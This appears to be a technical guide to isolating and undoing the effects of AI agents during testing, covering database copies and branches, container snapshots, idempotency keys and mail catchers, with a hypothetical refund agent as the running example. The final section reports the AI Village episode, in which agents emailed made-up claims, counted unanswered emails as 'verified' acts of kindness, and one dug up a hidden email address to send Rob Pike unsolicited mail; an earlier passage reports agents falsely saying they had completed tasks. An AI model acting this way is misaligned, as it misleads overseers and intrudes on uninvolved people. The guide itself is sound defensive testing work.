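The simplest method is to give every run a fresh copy of the database. This protects the original from anything the agent does inside the copy, including structural changes and statements that commit automatically. Every run also starts with the same sequence numbers, so two runs in separate copies may both issue refund 501, which matters if an outside service expects the number to be unique. Copying takes more time and storage as the data grows. *Git4Data* (Gou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a full copy of a 100 GB table took about 115 seconds and another 34 GB of compressed storage. Making such a copy for each of the shop's 120 runs would take nearly four hours, and just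 over 4 TB if the testers kept every copy.

In *BIRD-RL*, Qu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained agents to fix database queries using a fixed pool of database copies. Their software assigns each run one copy until the run ends, and marks the copy for reset if the agent changed anything. It resets marked copies just before the next run gets them, and uses a timeout to recover copies from runs that died. On their SQLite tasks, the pool used space 12.8 times as efficiently as before.

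A copy-on-write branch avoids most of the copying. A new branch contains only a reference to the existing data, and the database stores new data only for what someone changes. Gou and colleagues built branching into the MatrixOne database, where branching the same 100 GB table took 0.2 seconds and used 314 KB. Their version can also list the rows that differ between two branches. With 1,000 changed rows, this took 0.19 seconds, compared with 316 seconds for an ordinary query. A tester could use the list to see which orders the agent changed.

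A snapshot records the state of the database at one moment. In a database that never overwrites old data, a snapshot needs almost no extra storage at first, but the old data must stay on disk until the snapshot is deleted. Testers can read or restore a snapshot, but the agent can't work in it, and restoring it discards everyone's later changes. Agents working at the same time would each need their own branch or copy, made from the same snapshot.

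Point-in-time recovery returns a database to its state at a chosen moment. The testers restore an earlier backup and replay the database's log of changes up to that moment, such as 10:19 if the first wrong refund was at 10:20. This takes longer when the backup is larger or there is more log to replay. The testers don't have to choose the moment in advance, but the method works only if the agent can't delete the backup or the log.

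Testers can recover an old state without returning everything to it. MatrixOne keeps recent history, for example the last 24 hours, and can show a table as it stood at a given second. With an ordinary database, the testers can get the same view by recovering the old state into a separate copy. They can then read the three orders' old values and correct only those rows, keeping the other 37 refunds.

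| Method | Time and storage | Agents working at once | What the testers can undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transaction and rollback | Almost none for a short run | Several, if they change different rows | Uncommitted changes on one connection |
| Fresh copy | Both grow with the data: about 115 s and 34 GB for a 100 GB table | As many as the disk has room for | Everything in the database |
| Copy-on-write branch | 0.2 s and 314 KB for the same table in MatrixOne, then more as the agent changes data | From 20 to 1,000, depending on the product | Everything in the database |
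| Snapshot | Little at first, then more as the data changes | One, unless each gets its own branch or copy | Everything since the snapshot |
| Point-in-time recovery | A full backup and a continuous log, with a slow restore | One | Everything since any moment the log covers |

None of these methods covers the rest of the agent's environment. Ang, Huang and colleagues give the example of an agent that has loaded a database's structure into a running Python program. Branching only the database leaves the program with outdated information about it, and branching only the program lets the agent's database changes carry over from one attempt to another.

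### Measurements of database branching for agents

Companies designed database branches for human developers, but agents use them much more heavily. *Supporting Our AI Overlords* (2025) reports that on Neon, which hosts PostgreSQL databases, agents create 20 times as many branches as people and perform 50 times as many rollbacks.

*BranchBench* (Ang, Durand and colleagues, 2026) tested current database products on five workloads in which software branches a database, changes it, runs queries on the result and often deletes the branch. Each workload had a two-hour limit, and no product finished all five. Xata and TigerData took so long to create branches that the researchers left them out of the detailed comparison.

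The two strongest, Neon and Dolt, had opposite weaknesses. Neon gives each branch its own computing power. Its reads stayed fast, but creating a branch took 25 times as long as on Dolt, and switching to one took 1,500 times as long. Dolt runs all its branches in one process, so it branches almost instantly, but its reads were up to 4,000 times slower than Neon's as branches and changes accumulated. Dolt ran on the researchers' own server and Neon over a network, which explains some of Neon's delay.

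Neon's service also allowed only 20 live branches at a time. On a search task with 1,000 steps, Neon completed 33 before time ran out, while Dolt completed 170. A team with 120 runs could stay within Neon's limit by splitting them into six batches of 20.

Most of the five workloads are harder than a typical agent test. In the search task, branches are nested to a depth of 25, and many have to stay available so the software can return to them. In a typical test, such as one for refunds, the runs are independent. Each starts from the same database, and the testers discard the result after checking it.

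The simulation workload is closest to this. It creates 1,000 branches from one starting state, and each gets 50 changes and one query before being deleted. Neon completed 348 branches, and Dolt didn't finish the workload. Plain PostgreSQL completed all 1,000, both with transactions and with its own cloning feature. Each transaction lasted only for a few dozen statements, with no waiting for a model between them, so the result doesn't support wrapping a long agent run in a single transaction.

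The cloning feature, new in PostgreSQL 18, looks more promising for testers. It creates a copy-on-write copy of a whole database, but it needs a file system that supports such copies, such as XFS or Btrfs, and nobody else can be connected to the source database during cloning. Testers can meet the second condition by keeping a prepared copy that no application uses and cloning it for each run.

Gou and colleagues later ran versions of the same workloads on MatrixOne, with about 47 million rows. MatrixOne was 8 to 18 times as fast as Dolt on four of them. On the fifth, with 1,000 agents at once, MatrixOne finished in 400 seconds, while Dolt hadn't finished after two hours. With ten times as much data, MatrixOne took 600 seconds. Most of Gou's team work for the company that makes MatrixOne, and they describe the branching as an initial version they haven't yet tested on real agents' work. Their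 results show that fast branching for many agents is possible, but a tester should time the planned workload before relying on it.

### Choosing a method

The choice depends on the length of a run, the size of the database and the number of agents working at once. The testers can take the first of these that fits:

1. **Transaction.** Use one if a run lasts a few minutes at most and every change goes through a single connection that the testers control. The agent must not be able to send `COMMIT`, or any statement that commits by itself.
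2. **Fresh copy.** Multiply the size of the database by the number of agents working at once. If the result fits on the disk, and making a copy takes less time than a run, give every run its own copy.
3. **Copy-on-write branch.** Use branches if the copies would be too big or too slow. First open as many as the test will need and time the agent's usual queries on them.
4. **Snapshot and change log.** If nobody can copy or branch the database, run one agent at a time. Take a snapshot before each run, and keep the log in case the testers need a moment in between.

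Suppose the shop's orders database is 2 GB and ten agents work at once. The refund agent's tool may commit every update immediately, in which case the shop couldn't use a transaction to undo the updates. Ten copies need 20 GB, and at the speed Gou and colleagues measured, each takes about seven seconds to make. All 120 copies take under 15 minutes, so the shop should use fresh copies. With a 500 GB database, ten agents would need 5 TB and each copy would take almost half an hour, so branches would be the better choice.

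## Restoring files and machines, and restarting the agent

The refund agent also edits files, and many agents install packages, start programs and keep notes between sessions. Restoring the database doesn't undo any of these changes. To undo them, testers usually run the agent in an environment they can discard or roll back, such as a container or a virtual machine. These options restore different parts of the agent's environment, but none of them gives a restarted agent a record of what it has already sent.

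### Containers, virtual machines and version control

A container is a group of programs that runs on a host computer with its own view of the files. It starts from an image, a read-only package of the software and files that the agent needs. Most container software builds the file view in layers, with the image at the bottom and an empty writable layer on top. When the agent edits a file from the image, the system copies the file into the writable layer and changes the copy. When the agent deletes a file from the image, the system adds a marker to the writable layer that hides the original. Deleting the container discards the writable layer, so the next container started from that image has the original files.

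Using a new container for each run gives the testers a clean start with little effort. The common exception is a folder mounted from the host computer, which is stored outside the container's layers. If the shop mounts its real shared folder, the agent's edits to the refund policy will still be there after the container is gone, so the testers should mount a copy.

A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own operating system. A snapshot of one can include the disk, the memory or both. The memory holds the running programs, so a snapshot of both lets testers return to the middle of a task, with a script half finished and a browser tab still open.

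Version control, usually Git, records chosen versions of a project's files. It shows line by line what the agent changed, but it restores only recorded files, not running programs.

Dong, Du and colleagues (2026), in *DeltaBox*, compare these methods with two products that save whole agent environments, E2B and their own DeltaBox:

| Method | Time to save | Time to restore | Files | Running programs |
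|---|---|---|---|---|
| Git | 0.1–1 s | 0.1–1 s | Yes | No |
| Copy of a whole folder | 0.1–10 s | 0.1–10 s | Yes | No |
| Docker container, saved and restarted | 0.05–10 s | 1–10 s | Yes | No |
| Disk snapshot (Btrfs or LVM) | 0.01–0.1 s | 0.01–1 s | Yes | No |
| Firecracker virtual machine snapshot | 0.2–2 s | 0.12–0.7 s | No, needs a separate disk snapshot | Yes |
| E2B | 1.07 s | 0.42 s | Yes | Yes |
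| DeltaBox | 0.011 s | 0.002 s | Yes | Yes |

Testers need to restore files and running programs together. If they restore only the files, a program that is still running may hold contents in memory that no longer exist on disk, and if they restore only the program, it works on files that have changed since its memory was saved. Some coding agents reset their files with Git and lose the running program's state, which they can then recover only by repeating every earlier action. When Dong and colleagues measured a set-up of this kind, a restore took 14.2 seconds. Copying files took 4% of that time, and restarting the agent and repeating its actions took the rest.

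DeltaBox is faster because it saves only what has changed since the last snapshot. In the coding tasks that Dong and colleagues measured, an average step changed 12.2% of the memory and about 0.005% of the files. The extra speed matters for software that rolls an agent back hundreds of times while searching for a solution, but a second per snapshot is acceptable for 120 refund runs.

Many agent products have a built-in restore function, and testers should check its limits before relying on it. Wu and colleagues describe two. Hermes, a general-purpose agent, can save a copy of the project before it writes a file or runs a command that it recognises as destructive. By default it keeps at most 20 copies per project and skips files over 10 MB, so a large export of the shop's orders might have no copy. Cline, a coding agent, lets the user restore the files, the task history or both.

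Restoring only the files or only the agent's memory can produce a combination that never existed. An agent may remember that a file passed a check, although the file has since gone back to a version that nobody checked. Wu and colleagues found mismatches of this general kind in all five frameworks they tested. After any partial restore, testers should repeat the checks that the agent relies on.

### How often to take a snapshot

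A run of a few minutes needs only the copy it started from. A run that lasts for hours needs periodic snapshots, because a rollback loses all the work since the last one, but the agent has to wait while each snapshot is taken. Young's *A First Order Approximation to the Optimum Checkpoint Interval* (1974) derives the interval that wastes the least time. *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function* (Saxena, Hukerikar and colleagues, 2024) gives a shorter derivation.

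Let *S* be the time the agent waits for a snapshot, *F* the average time between rollbacks, and *T* the interval between snapshots. Between two rollbacks the agent waits for *F*/*T* snapshots, and the rollback then loses half an interval of work on average. The time wasted per rollback is

*F* × *S* / *T* + *T* / 2

plus the time the restore itself takes, which is the same whatever the interval. As *T* grows, the saving cost falls and the lost work rises. The total is lowest where its slope is zero, which is where *F* × *S* / *T*² = 1/2, so

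*T* = √(2 × *S* × *F*)

If a snapshot takes 2 seconds and the testers roll back once an hour on average, *T* = √(2 × 2 × 3,600) = √14,400 = 120 seconds. Other intervals waste more:

| Interval | Snapshots per hour | Time spent saving | Average work lost | Total wasted per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 s | 120 | 240 s | 15 s | 255 s |
| 60 s | 60 | 120 s | 30 s | 150 s |
| **120 s** | 30 | 60 s | 60 s | **120 s** |
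| 240 s | 15 | 30 s | 120 s | 150 s |
| 600 s | 6 | 12 s | 300 s | 312 s |

Halving or doubling the best interval wastes only another 30 seconds an hour, so a rough estimate of the rollback rate is good enough. Young's example was an IBM computer that went 14.72 hours between failures and took 15 seconds to save its state, which gave an interval of 21 minutes.

The formula assumes that failures happen randomly at a steady rate. Young admitted that real failures cluster, because people often believe they have fixed a cause when they haven't. Agents' mistakes probably cluster too, around difficult requests and risky tools, which is a reason to take an extra snapshot just before a risky action, even if none is due. *A Scalable and Extensible Checkpointing Scheme for Massively Parallel Simulations* (2017) adds that the time a snapshot takes must be constant and short compared with the time between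 failures. A team that has never run the agent also has to guess *F*.

Young also assumed that someone notices a failure immediately, but testers often don't. Saxena and colleagues conclude that when detection takes longer than the usual interval, the best interval is slightly longer than the detection delay. *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing* (2013) finds instead that Young's formula still holds approximately, however long detection takes. The 2013 result is the better guide for testers who keep their old snapshots, because a ten-minute detection delay then adds ten minutes of lost work at any interval.

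The delay in noticing an error affects how many snapshots to keep. The testers noticed the error on request 17 after ten minutes. With a snapshot every two minutes, the latest five would already contain the error, so the testers would have to restore the sixth.

### Later work that a restore destroys

Suppose the agent adds a wrong line to the refund log at 10:20 and an employee adds a correct one at 10:25. If the testers restore the 10:15 copy at 10:30, both lines disappear.

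Waghmare and Sufi tested three ways of undoing an agent's edit to a text file. A whole snapshot simply puts the old file back. An unchanged-only guard does the same, but only if nobody has edited the file since the agent did. A three-way merge compares the original file, the agent's version and the current version, and tries to remove only the agent's edit. The researchers tried each method in four situations with four variants of the file, which makes 48 observations:

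| Situation | Whole snapshot | Unchanged-only guard | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| No later edit | Restored the file | Restored the file | Restored the file |
| Later edit to another paragraph | Erased the later edit | Left the file alone | Removed the agent's edit, kept the later one |
| Later edit to the same line | Erased the later edit | Left the file alone | Left the file alone |
| No saved copy available | Agent's edit blocked beforehand | Agent's edit blocked beforehand | Agent's edit blocked beforehand |

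All four file variants gave the same result in every cell. The guard never destroyed anyone's work, but whenever a colleague had edited the file, it left the agent's mistake in place for a person to correct. The merge avoided this manual correction when the edits were in different paragraphs. These were small text files, and nobody edited them during a restore, so the results don't show how well merging would work on a spreadsheet or in a busy shared folder.

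The same problem appeared in Git and in the SQLite database. A Git commit is a recorded set of changes, and the usual way to undo the latest one is to move the project back by one commit. This worked when the agent's commit was the latest. When a colleague had committed after the agent, the same command removed the colleague's commit from the branch and left the agent's in place, although the colleague's file stayed on disk. A guard that first checked whether the agent's commit was still the latest did not run the command in this case.

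In SQLite, the agent created a table, and somebody else then added a row to it. Deleting the table to undo the agent's change also erased that row. The database now matched its original state, so a check that only compared "before" with "after" would have passed. A restore needs to check both that the agent's change is gone and that everybody else's changes are still there.

Undoing a Git commit can also lose information even when nobody else has changed anything. While Git is combining two branches, it keeps marker files that record what it is merging. Waghmare and Sufi let the agent's tool commit in the middle of a merge and then undid the commit. In both cases they tried, this restored the files and the branch but not the merge markers, so the next commit would look like an ordinary commit rather than a merge. They had rated Git commits as restorable (R1), but this result means the rating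 needs a condition.

When an agent works in a copy that no one else uses, restoring that copy doesn't erase anyone's later work. Testers who let an agent into a shared folder or a live project should save the old version of each item it changes and reverse those changes one at a time.

### Drafts in a browser

An agent that works through a web browser can destroy unsaved text by closing a tab. Waghmare and Sufi put drafts into test pages in three browsers, closed the tabs, and tried to recover the text. They tested each case with two drafts, then repeated it and got the same results.

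| Type of draft | Visiting the page again, any browser | Reopening the closed tab, Chromium 158 and Firefox 160 | Reopening the closed tab, Safari 18.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text box, not saved | Empty | Full text | Empty |
| Plain text box, saved in storage tied to the tab | Empty | Full text | Empty |
| Plain text box, page saves every edit | Full text | Full text | Full text |
| Plain text box, page saved only the first edit | First edit only | Full text | First edit only |
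| Rich-text editor, not saved | Empty | Empty | Empty |

Restarting the browser lost more text than closing a tab. After a restart in Chromium or Firefox, only text that the page itself had saved came back, and with a fresh browser profile nothing did. The tests didn't cover restarts in Safari. A new container normally starts with a fresh profile, so testers should expect to lose every draft when they replace the container. The browsers ran under different test software, which may explain part of the difference between them.

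Testers can't give "close the tab" the same reversibility class on every website. If an agent has to work in someone's real browser, testers can have the agent's software copy the text out of a form before closing the tab.

### Requests that a restarted agent repeats

Restoring an agent to an earlier point deletes its memory of what it did afterwards, so the restored agent paid Bob a second time. The bank's check for duplicates didn't catch the second payment because the agent had made up a new reference number.

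Ordinary programs rarely cause this problem because a restarted program can send exactly the same request again. A language model writes its request afresh. Zheng and colleagues point out that tiny rounding differences in the chips can change the wording even at a temperature of zero, the setting meant to make a model's output as repeatable as possible. A filter that looks for identical messages will miss a repeated email if a few words have changed.

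They also looked through the issue reports for 12 agent frameworks, the software packages that developers use to build agents. They found complaints about repeated or leftover effects of tool calls in all 12, and found no framework that guaranteed each call would take effect only once. The complaints don't show how often these problems happen.

In *Resume Means Resume*, Khan (2026) tested how five frameworks restart, using small programs in place of language models to limit the effect of chance. LangGraph skipped completed work after a planned pause, but after a crash it reran a completed task even though it had already saved the result. CrewAI promises in its documentation to resume "without re-running completed work", but it reran a completed step in Khan's test. LlamaIndex tells developers who use its Workflows framework to make earlier steps safe to repeat. These findings apply to particular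 versions from July 2026, so testers should try a crash and restart on the version they will use.

Khan also found that one human approval can trigger the same action several times. When several processes resumed the same paused LangGraph task at once, each usually carried out the approved action. In 36 of 40 combinations of settings, every process did so every time. If the refund agent pauses for approval and two copies of its software resume the task, the shop may pay the refund twice after one approval.

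Restoring an agent from a snapshot can also restore a single-use approval that the agent used after the snapshot was taken. The restored agent has no memory of having used it. In Zheng and colleagues' trials, a service that checked only whether the approval was genuine accepted it again both times, while a service that kept a list of used approvals rejected every reuse. Testers who can't confirm that a service keeps such a list should cancel all outstanding approvals before restarting the agent.

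### Idempotency keys

An idempotency key is a label that the sender attaches to a request. The service carries out the request and stores the result under the key. If another request arrives with the same key, the service returns the stored result instead of repeating the action. Payment services such as Stripe also reject a request that reuses a key with different details. If the agent sent a second request to refund $40 for the kettle with the same key, it would get back the record of the first refund, while a request for $45 with that key would produce an error for someone to look into.

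The key protects against a repeat only if the repeat carries the same key. Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, compute it from four things:

`key = hash(agent_id, action_type, payload, timestamp_bucket)`

The hash is a short fingerprint of the text, the payload is the content of the request, and the timestamp bucket is the period in which the agent made the request. This key works when software promptly resends a stored request. After a restore, the agent may word the payload differently or the clock may have moved into the next period, and either change produces a new key.

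For the refund test, a key based on the task, such as `run-2/request-17/refund`, is safer. It stays the same however the agent words its request. It includes the run number because the service would otherwise treat the refunds in the second and third runs as repeats and ignore them. The testers' software should attach the key, replacing any that the agent supplies, so that restoring the agent can't change it. The testers should also find out how long the service stores keys.

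Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, measured how much keys help, using 25,930 trials with nine models and six simulated services. The agents had to complete tasks such as billing customers while some requests went wrong, and Li counted what the services had actually done. The experiment didn't involve restoring agents, so they still remembered their first attempt, but they similarly had to decide whether to resend a request without knowing if the first one had worked.

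In the simplest case, where a service carried out a request but its reply got lost, the stronger models checked before trying again and duplicated the action in only 0.5% of trials. When the original request was still on its way, they checked, found nothing, sent another, and duplicated the action in 56% of trials. When the network delivered one request twice, the action was duplicated in 74% of trials, because no error appeared and the agent had no reason to check.

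An agent can't tell a delayed request from a lost one by checking the service's records, because the records look the same until the delayed request arrives. So when the agent decides whether to retry, it risks either doing the work twice or leaving it undone.

Waiting helps if the longest possible delay is short and known. With a fixed delay of 90 seconds, agents that had to wait two minutes before checking completed 99% of tasks with no duplicate. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, agents that waited an hour completed only 84% with no duplicate, and the average task took 50 simulated minutes. With keys on every request and software to attach them, agents completed 94% with no duplicate, and the average task took a minute and a half.

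Across all the faults, offering a key for every action that needed one cut the duplicate rate from 28% to 4% with no other change. The agents used the keys in 98% of trials without being told to. Every remaining duplicate involved an agent that left the key off its first attempt or changed it when retrying, in one case by adding "retry1" to the end. This is a strong reason not to leave the choice of key to the agent.

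Li also found that agents duplicated actions less often when they had no way to check the result (13% of trials) than when they could look it up (about 30%). Without a way to check, they usually asked a person, who could find out what had happened. In 90% of the trials with a duplicate, the agent reported that it had completed the task, which is another reason to count the refunds in the payment service's own records.

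### ACRFence's record of irreversible effects

Many services, including ordinary email, don't accept keys. Zheng and colleagues propose ACRFence for these cases. It sits between the agent and its tools and logs every irreversible call, including the tool, the arguments and the branch of the agent's history. The log is stored outside the agent's saved state, so a restore doesn't erase it.

After a restore, a second language model compares each new call with the log. It ignores details that change from run to run, such as reference numbers and times, and looks at those that show what the agent is trying to do, such as the amount and the recipient. The result determines what happens next:

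- If the call means the same as an earlier one, ACRFence returns the recorded response and doesn't send the call again. Zheng and colleagues call this a replay.
- If the call means something different, for example a payment to another person, ACRFence blocks it and shows the earlier record. The call can go ahead only as an explicit fork, a new branch of the agent's history with its own label.
- If the call reuses a spent approval, ACRFence warns the agent before it tries.

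In Bob's case, the restored agent would ask to send him $500 under a new reference. ACRFence would match the amount and recipient to the first transfer, return that transfer's receipt, and let the agent continue.

Zheng and colleagues haven't built the remedy, so their experiments only establish the problem. They acknowledge that the comparing model could misjudge a call or that an attacker could mislead it. A customer who is owed two separate $40 refunds is a hard case, because a replay would withhold the second refund.

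The refund test can use a simpler version without a model. Each request has a number and should lead to one refund and one email. The testers' software can write "request 17, refund" to a log before it sends the call, and block any further refund for request 17 until a person has looked at it. It has to write the entry first because a crash just after the payment would otherwise leave no record (the output commit problem). If an entry has no confirmed result, the testers know which payment to look up.

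### Memory that outlives a reset

Some agents keep notes about users and past tasks for later sessions. Testers often store these notes outside the container so that they last, but an agent restarted in a new container then still has them. A refund agent that noted "this customer's kettle was cracked" in its first run would have an unfair advantage in the second.

Deleting a note from an agent's memory may not remove its contents. The survey *Always-On Agents* describes systems in which a deleted memory remains in a summary the agent wrote earlier or in a search index. Other systems "forget" old notes only by lowering their priority, so a relevant query can still retrieve them. For a test, restoring the entire memory store, including its summaries and indexes, from a copy made before the run is safer than deleting individual notes.

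Few researchers have worked on rollback. The survey counts 27 works that offer it, compared with 269 on retrieving memories and 66 on forgetting them. Those 27 cover three different abilities: reverting a stored fact, compensating for a half-finished task, and undoing an effect on the outside world. According to the survey, almost certainly fewer than 27 can do the last of these.

Agents can also change their own instructions and tools. In *EvoUndo*, Sah, Jain and colleagues (2026) studied whether such changes can be undone. They gave a model 600 tasks that called for a change to an agent's scaffolding, such as a new tool or a longer time limit, and asked it to supply both the change and a way to undo it. The change worked in 478 cases. In 197 of those, about 41%, the undo method failed when the researchers tried it from a range of starting states.

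The right way to undo a change often depends on what was there before. If an agent sets a time limit to 60 seconds, undoing it means restoring the old value, such as 30, or deleting the setting if there wasn't one before. EvoUndo therefore records the old state before each change and tests the undo procedure from several starting states before accepting the change.

At first, the model repaired none of its 197 failed procedures when given feedback from the tests. The main obstacle was that its undo commands covered only settings, prompts, tools and request routing. When Sah and colleagues added commands for files, network connections, event triggers and the order of processing steps, the model repaired 180 of the 197 within four attempts. More detailed feedback led to repairs in 38 of 48 cases where the original commands were enough.

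EvoUndo's success rate was lower on 300 new tasks. It was 49.7% when a procedure had to work from only two starting states to be accepted, but some accepted procedures later failed. When a procedure had to work from 20 starting states, the success rate fell to 35%, and the researchers saw no accepted procedures fail later.

A simpler method did better. Sah and colleagues had an agent change its scaffolding, made a second, legitimate change, and then tried to undo only the first:

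| Method | Later change elsewhere | Later change in the same part |
|---|---|---|
| Restore a full snapshot | 0 of 300 | 0 of 300 |
| Restore only the values that the agent changed | 300 of 300 | 159 of 300 |
| EvoUndo's written procedure | 243 of 300 | 131 of 300 |

Restoring the full snapshot failed every time because it erased the later change, as it did with the text files. EvoUndo didn't recover any task that restoring the saved values couldn't. EvoUndo's written procedures may still be useful where nobody can save and put back the old value directly, but Sah and colleagues didn't show an advantage there.

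The experiments used simulated scaffolding and didn't include external services. If an agent gives itself a new email tool and uses it, removing the tool won't unsend the emails. When a test isn't about self-modification, testers can avoid the problem by keeping the agent's prompts and tool definitions in read-only files and reloading them for each run.

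## Keeping test email away from real recipients

Restoring the system can't recall a sent email, so testers have to make sure before the run that the agent's messages will go somewhere harmless. This is fairly easy if all mail goes through one server that the testers choose, but an agent with a browser or open internet access has other ways to send it.

### How a message leaves the sender's control

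Mail servers pass messages to each other using the Simple Mail Transfer Protocol (SMTP). Klensin (2008), in *Simple Mail Transfer Protocol*, sets out the rules in a standard usually cited as RFC 5321. When the shop's software emails a customer about a refund, the exchange goes like this:

| Step | The shop's software sends | The server replies | Can the shop's software still cancel? |
|---|---|---|---|
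| Greeting | `EHLO shop.test` | `250` and a list of its features | Yes |
| Sender | `MAIL FROM:<refunds@shop.test>` | `250 OK` | Yes |
| Recipient | `RCPT TO:<request-17@customers.test>` | `250 OK`, or `550` if no such mailbox exists | Yes |
| Data | `DATA` | `354`, meaning "send the text" | Yes, by closing the connection |
| Message | The message, then a line containing only a full stop | `250 OK` | No |

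Until the `DATA` step, the shop's software can send `RSET`, which makes the server discard the sender and recipients. Once the server sends the final `250 OK`, it is responsible for the message and must either deliver it or report the failure by email. An `RSET` sent after that reply does nothing, and SMTP has no command for taking a message back.

If the connection breaks between the full stop and the reply, the shop's software may send the message again, and the customer may get two copies.

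The server that accepts the message is often the shop's own mail provider, which passes it on to the customer's. The agent loses control at the first `250 OK`, even if the message then waits in the provider's queue. (Some teams hold outgoing mail there on purpose, so that a person can review it.)

The server delivers to the addresses in the `RCPT` commands, known as the envelope. The "To" line that people see is part of the message and doesn't have to match the envelope. A blind-copied address normally appears only in the envelope, so testers who check only the "To" line will miss it.

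### Where to send test mail instead

A mail catcher is a test server that accepts every message and delivers none, so the agent gets a normal reply but no mail reaches a real recipient. Klensin calls silently dropping accepted mail "extremely dangerous" on the open internet, because senders take `250 OK` to mean that the server will deliver the message or report a failure.

Mailpit is a free mail catcher with a web page for reading captured messages and an interface other programs can use to fetch them. Testers enter its address and port (1025 by default) in the application's mail settings. Mailpit can also replace sendmail, a program that many applications use to send mail, so it can catch messages from scripts that call sendmail directly and ignore the application's settings.

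Testers should check how long their catcher keeps messages. By default, Mailpit keeps the latest 500, so if an agent got stuck and sent 600, the first 100 would be gone. In Laradock's setup, the catcher holds mail only in memory and loses it on a restart. Exporting the messages at the end of each run avoids both problems.

Recipient rewriting can show whether a real provider would accept the message and how it would look in a customer's inbox, which a catcher can't. Just before sending, the software replaces every recipient with one test inbox and sends the message through the real provider. It has to replace the envelope addresses, including those for copies and blind copies, because changing only the "To" line would still deliver the message to the customer. It should also save the original addresses in an extra header so that testers can see who would have received the message. Rewriting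 happens in one application, so mail sent any other way keeps its original recipients.

Some sending services provide a mailbox simulator for testing failed deliveries. With Amazon SES, a message to `bounce@simulator.amazonses.com` produces a delivery failure, and one to `complaint@simulator.amazonses.com` produces the notice the shop would get if a customer marked its email as spam. The shop can then test how it handles both without damaging its reputation as a sender. The messages go through a live service, so the account still needs its own limits. New SES accounts can send only to the simulator and to addresses the owner has verified, and testers can leave their account in that state.

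Giving test customers addresses at reserved domains also protects real recipients. RFC 2606 (1999) and RFC 6761 (2013) reserve certain domain names for tests and documentation, including `example.com` and every name ending in `.test`, `.example` or `.invalid`. Nobody can register a `.test` domain on the public internet, so mail to `request-17@customers.test` can't reach a real customer even if every other safeguard fails. A made-up address at an ordinary domain might belong to someone. Klensin's sample exchanges use names such as `foo.com`, and he warns readers not to copy them into code or configuration files.

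A reserved address prevents delivery but doesn't save the message for inspection, so the shop should use both `.test` addresses and a mail catcher for the refund test.

### How mail escapes

Test messages can bypass the catcher and reach customers in several ways, and testers can check for each one.

Copied production data may contain real email addresses. Before the run, testers should replace every customer's address with one ending in `.test`, then search the copy for any address with a different ending. The search should cover the shared folder and free-text fields such as delivery notes, where customers often put a second address. These steps won't help if the agent can look up addresses on the web.

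Many sending services accept mail through web requests instead of SMTP, and changing the SMTP settings has no effect on those requests. Nylas (2026), for instance, offers agents a real mailbox that programs can reach either way. Testers should search the configuration for live sending keys, remove them, and confirm that a web request to the service now fails. If a test has to use a live mailbox, they can set limits with the provider. Nylas can block outgoing messages by recipient. Nylas' *Set policies on an AI agent inbox* also recommends checks in the developer's own sending code, because "you can't trust the model to police itself".

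An agent with a browser can send real email through a webmail site, using either an account that is already logged in or a new one it registers. The safest arrangement is a fresh browser profile and a short list of permitted websites. Testers can check this by trying to open a few webmail sites from inside the agent's environment.

Mail software may also have a fallback server. In one of Klensin's examples, the sender can't reach the preferred server and connects to the next one on the list. If the shop's settings list the catcher first and the live provider second, a crash of the catcher sends the rest of the test to real inboxes. Testers can check for this by stopping the catcher and sending a message, which should fail. Mailpit can also pass captured messages on to a real server, so testers should leave that feature off or at least restrict it to their own addresses.

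Blocking the mail ports catches some of the mistakes that these checks miss. Mail servers send to each other on port 25, and applications usually submit mail on port 587 or 465. Some providers also accept it on 2525. Testers should block all four ports for every machine in the test environment and try connecting on each one from the agent's command line. The block won't stop email sent through web requests or webmail, which use the same port as ordinary browsing.

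Finally, testers can send a message with a unique code, such as `check-4821`, in the subject. They should address it to a real mailbox of their own outside the test environment, because a `.test` address would never receive it. They send one copy by each route the agent could use, such as its email tool, the command line and the shop's website. Every copy must appear in the catcher and none in the outside mailbox. Real mail can arrive late, so they should also confirm that the live provider's sending log is empty.

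### The AI Village emails

The non-profit Sage runs AI Village, an experiment in which agents built on different companies' models pursue open-ended goals together. Each agent has its own computer, internet access and a Gmail account. Sage provided the accounts to see how well agents could do real-world jobs such as running a shop or organising an event.

In autumn 2025, several Claude agents tried to email charities and games journalists about projects they had built. Tekofsky's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* reports roughly 300 attempts, most with made-up claims about charity partnerships or the use of a game. Only dozens arrived, because the agents sent the rest to addresses that didn't exist.

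On 22 December, the organisers asked ten agents to perform as many acts of kindness as they could by the end of the week. An act counted only if the recipient confirmed that they appreciated it. AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025), the organisers' page on the episode, includes a summary by Claude Sonnet 4.5, which the organisers warn may contain errors. According to the summary, two agents sent 35 thank-you emails on the first day. The agents checked that each message had appeared in Gmail's Sent folder, and by Christmas Eve they had counted 118 "verified" acts, although hardly anyone had replied. They had verified only that they had sent the emails, which was much easier than finding out whether the recipients appreciated them.

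One agent, Claude Opus 4.5, found that adding `.patch` to the web address of a code change on GitHub revealed the programmer's email address, even if their profile hid it. On Christmas Day, it used this method to find the address of Rob Pike, a co-creator of the Go programming language, and emailed him. Pike responded with a furious public post. Willison (2025) reconstructed the events from the experiment's logs in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop "act of kindness"*. The agent reported finding the address at 18:37 UTC and sending the email at 18:43, with no human review in between. It typed the message into the ordinary Gmail page, so a mail catcher would not have received it.

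Two other well-known programmers, Dan Abramov and Guido van Rossum, complained to the agents. Van Rossum replied "Stop." On 26 December, the organisers told the agents not to email anyone who hadn't contacted them first, and added the rule to their prompt. Later that day, they banned comments and code submissions on GitHub. The agents stopped their campaigns. Adam Binksmith, a co-creator of the project, replied to Willison that the organisers probably should have changed the prompt when the agents first started emailing organisations.

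The organisers later added an approval step, which Binksmith describes in *How the AI Village works*. Before contacting a real person, an agent uses a tool to submit the recipient and the content for approval. The organisers approve the request only if they expect the message to provide substantial value to the recipient. Agents had often overestimated or ignored that value. Agents don't need approval to answer people who wrote to them first, or to contact AIs outside the project.

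Both changes work only if the agent obeys. If the organisers deny a request, the agent is told not to send the message, but it still has a working Gmail account. Willison at first thought that the organisers should have disabled the accounts, then realised that an agent with an open browser could register for webmail elsewhere. A list of permitted websites could prevent that, but it would also prevent most of what the organisers wanted to observe. The refund test doesn't need the open internet, so the shop can block Gmail and other webmail instead of relying on a prompt.

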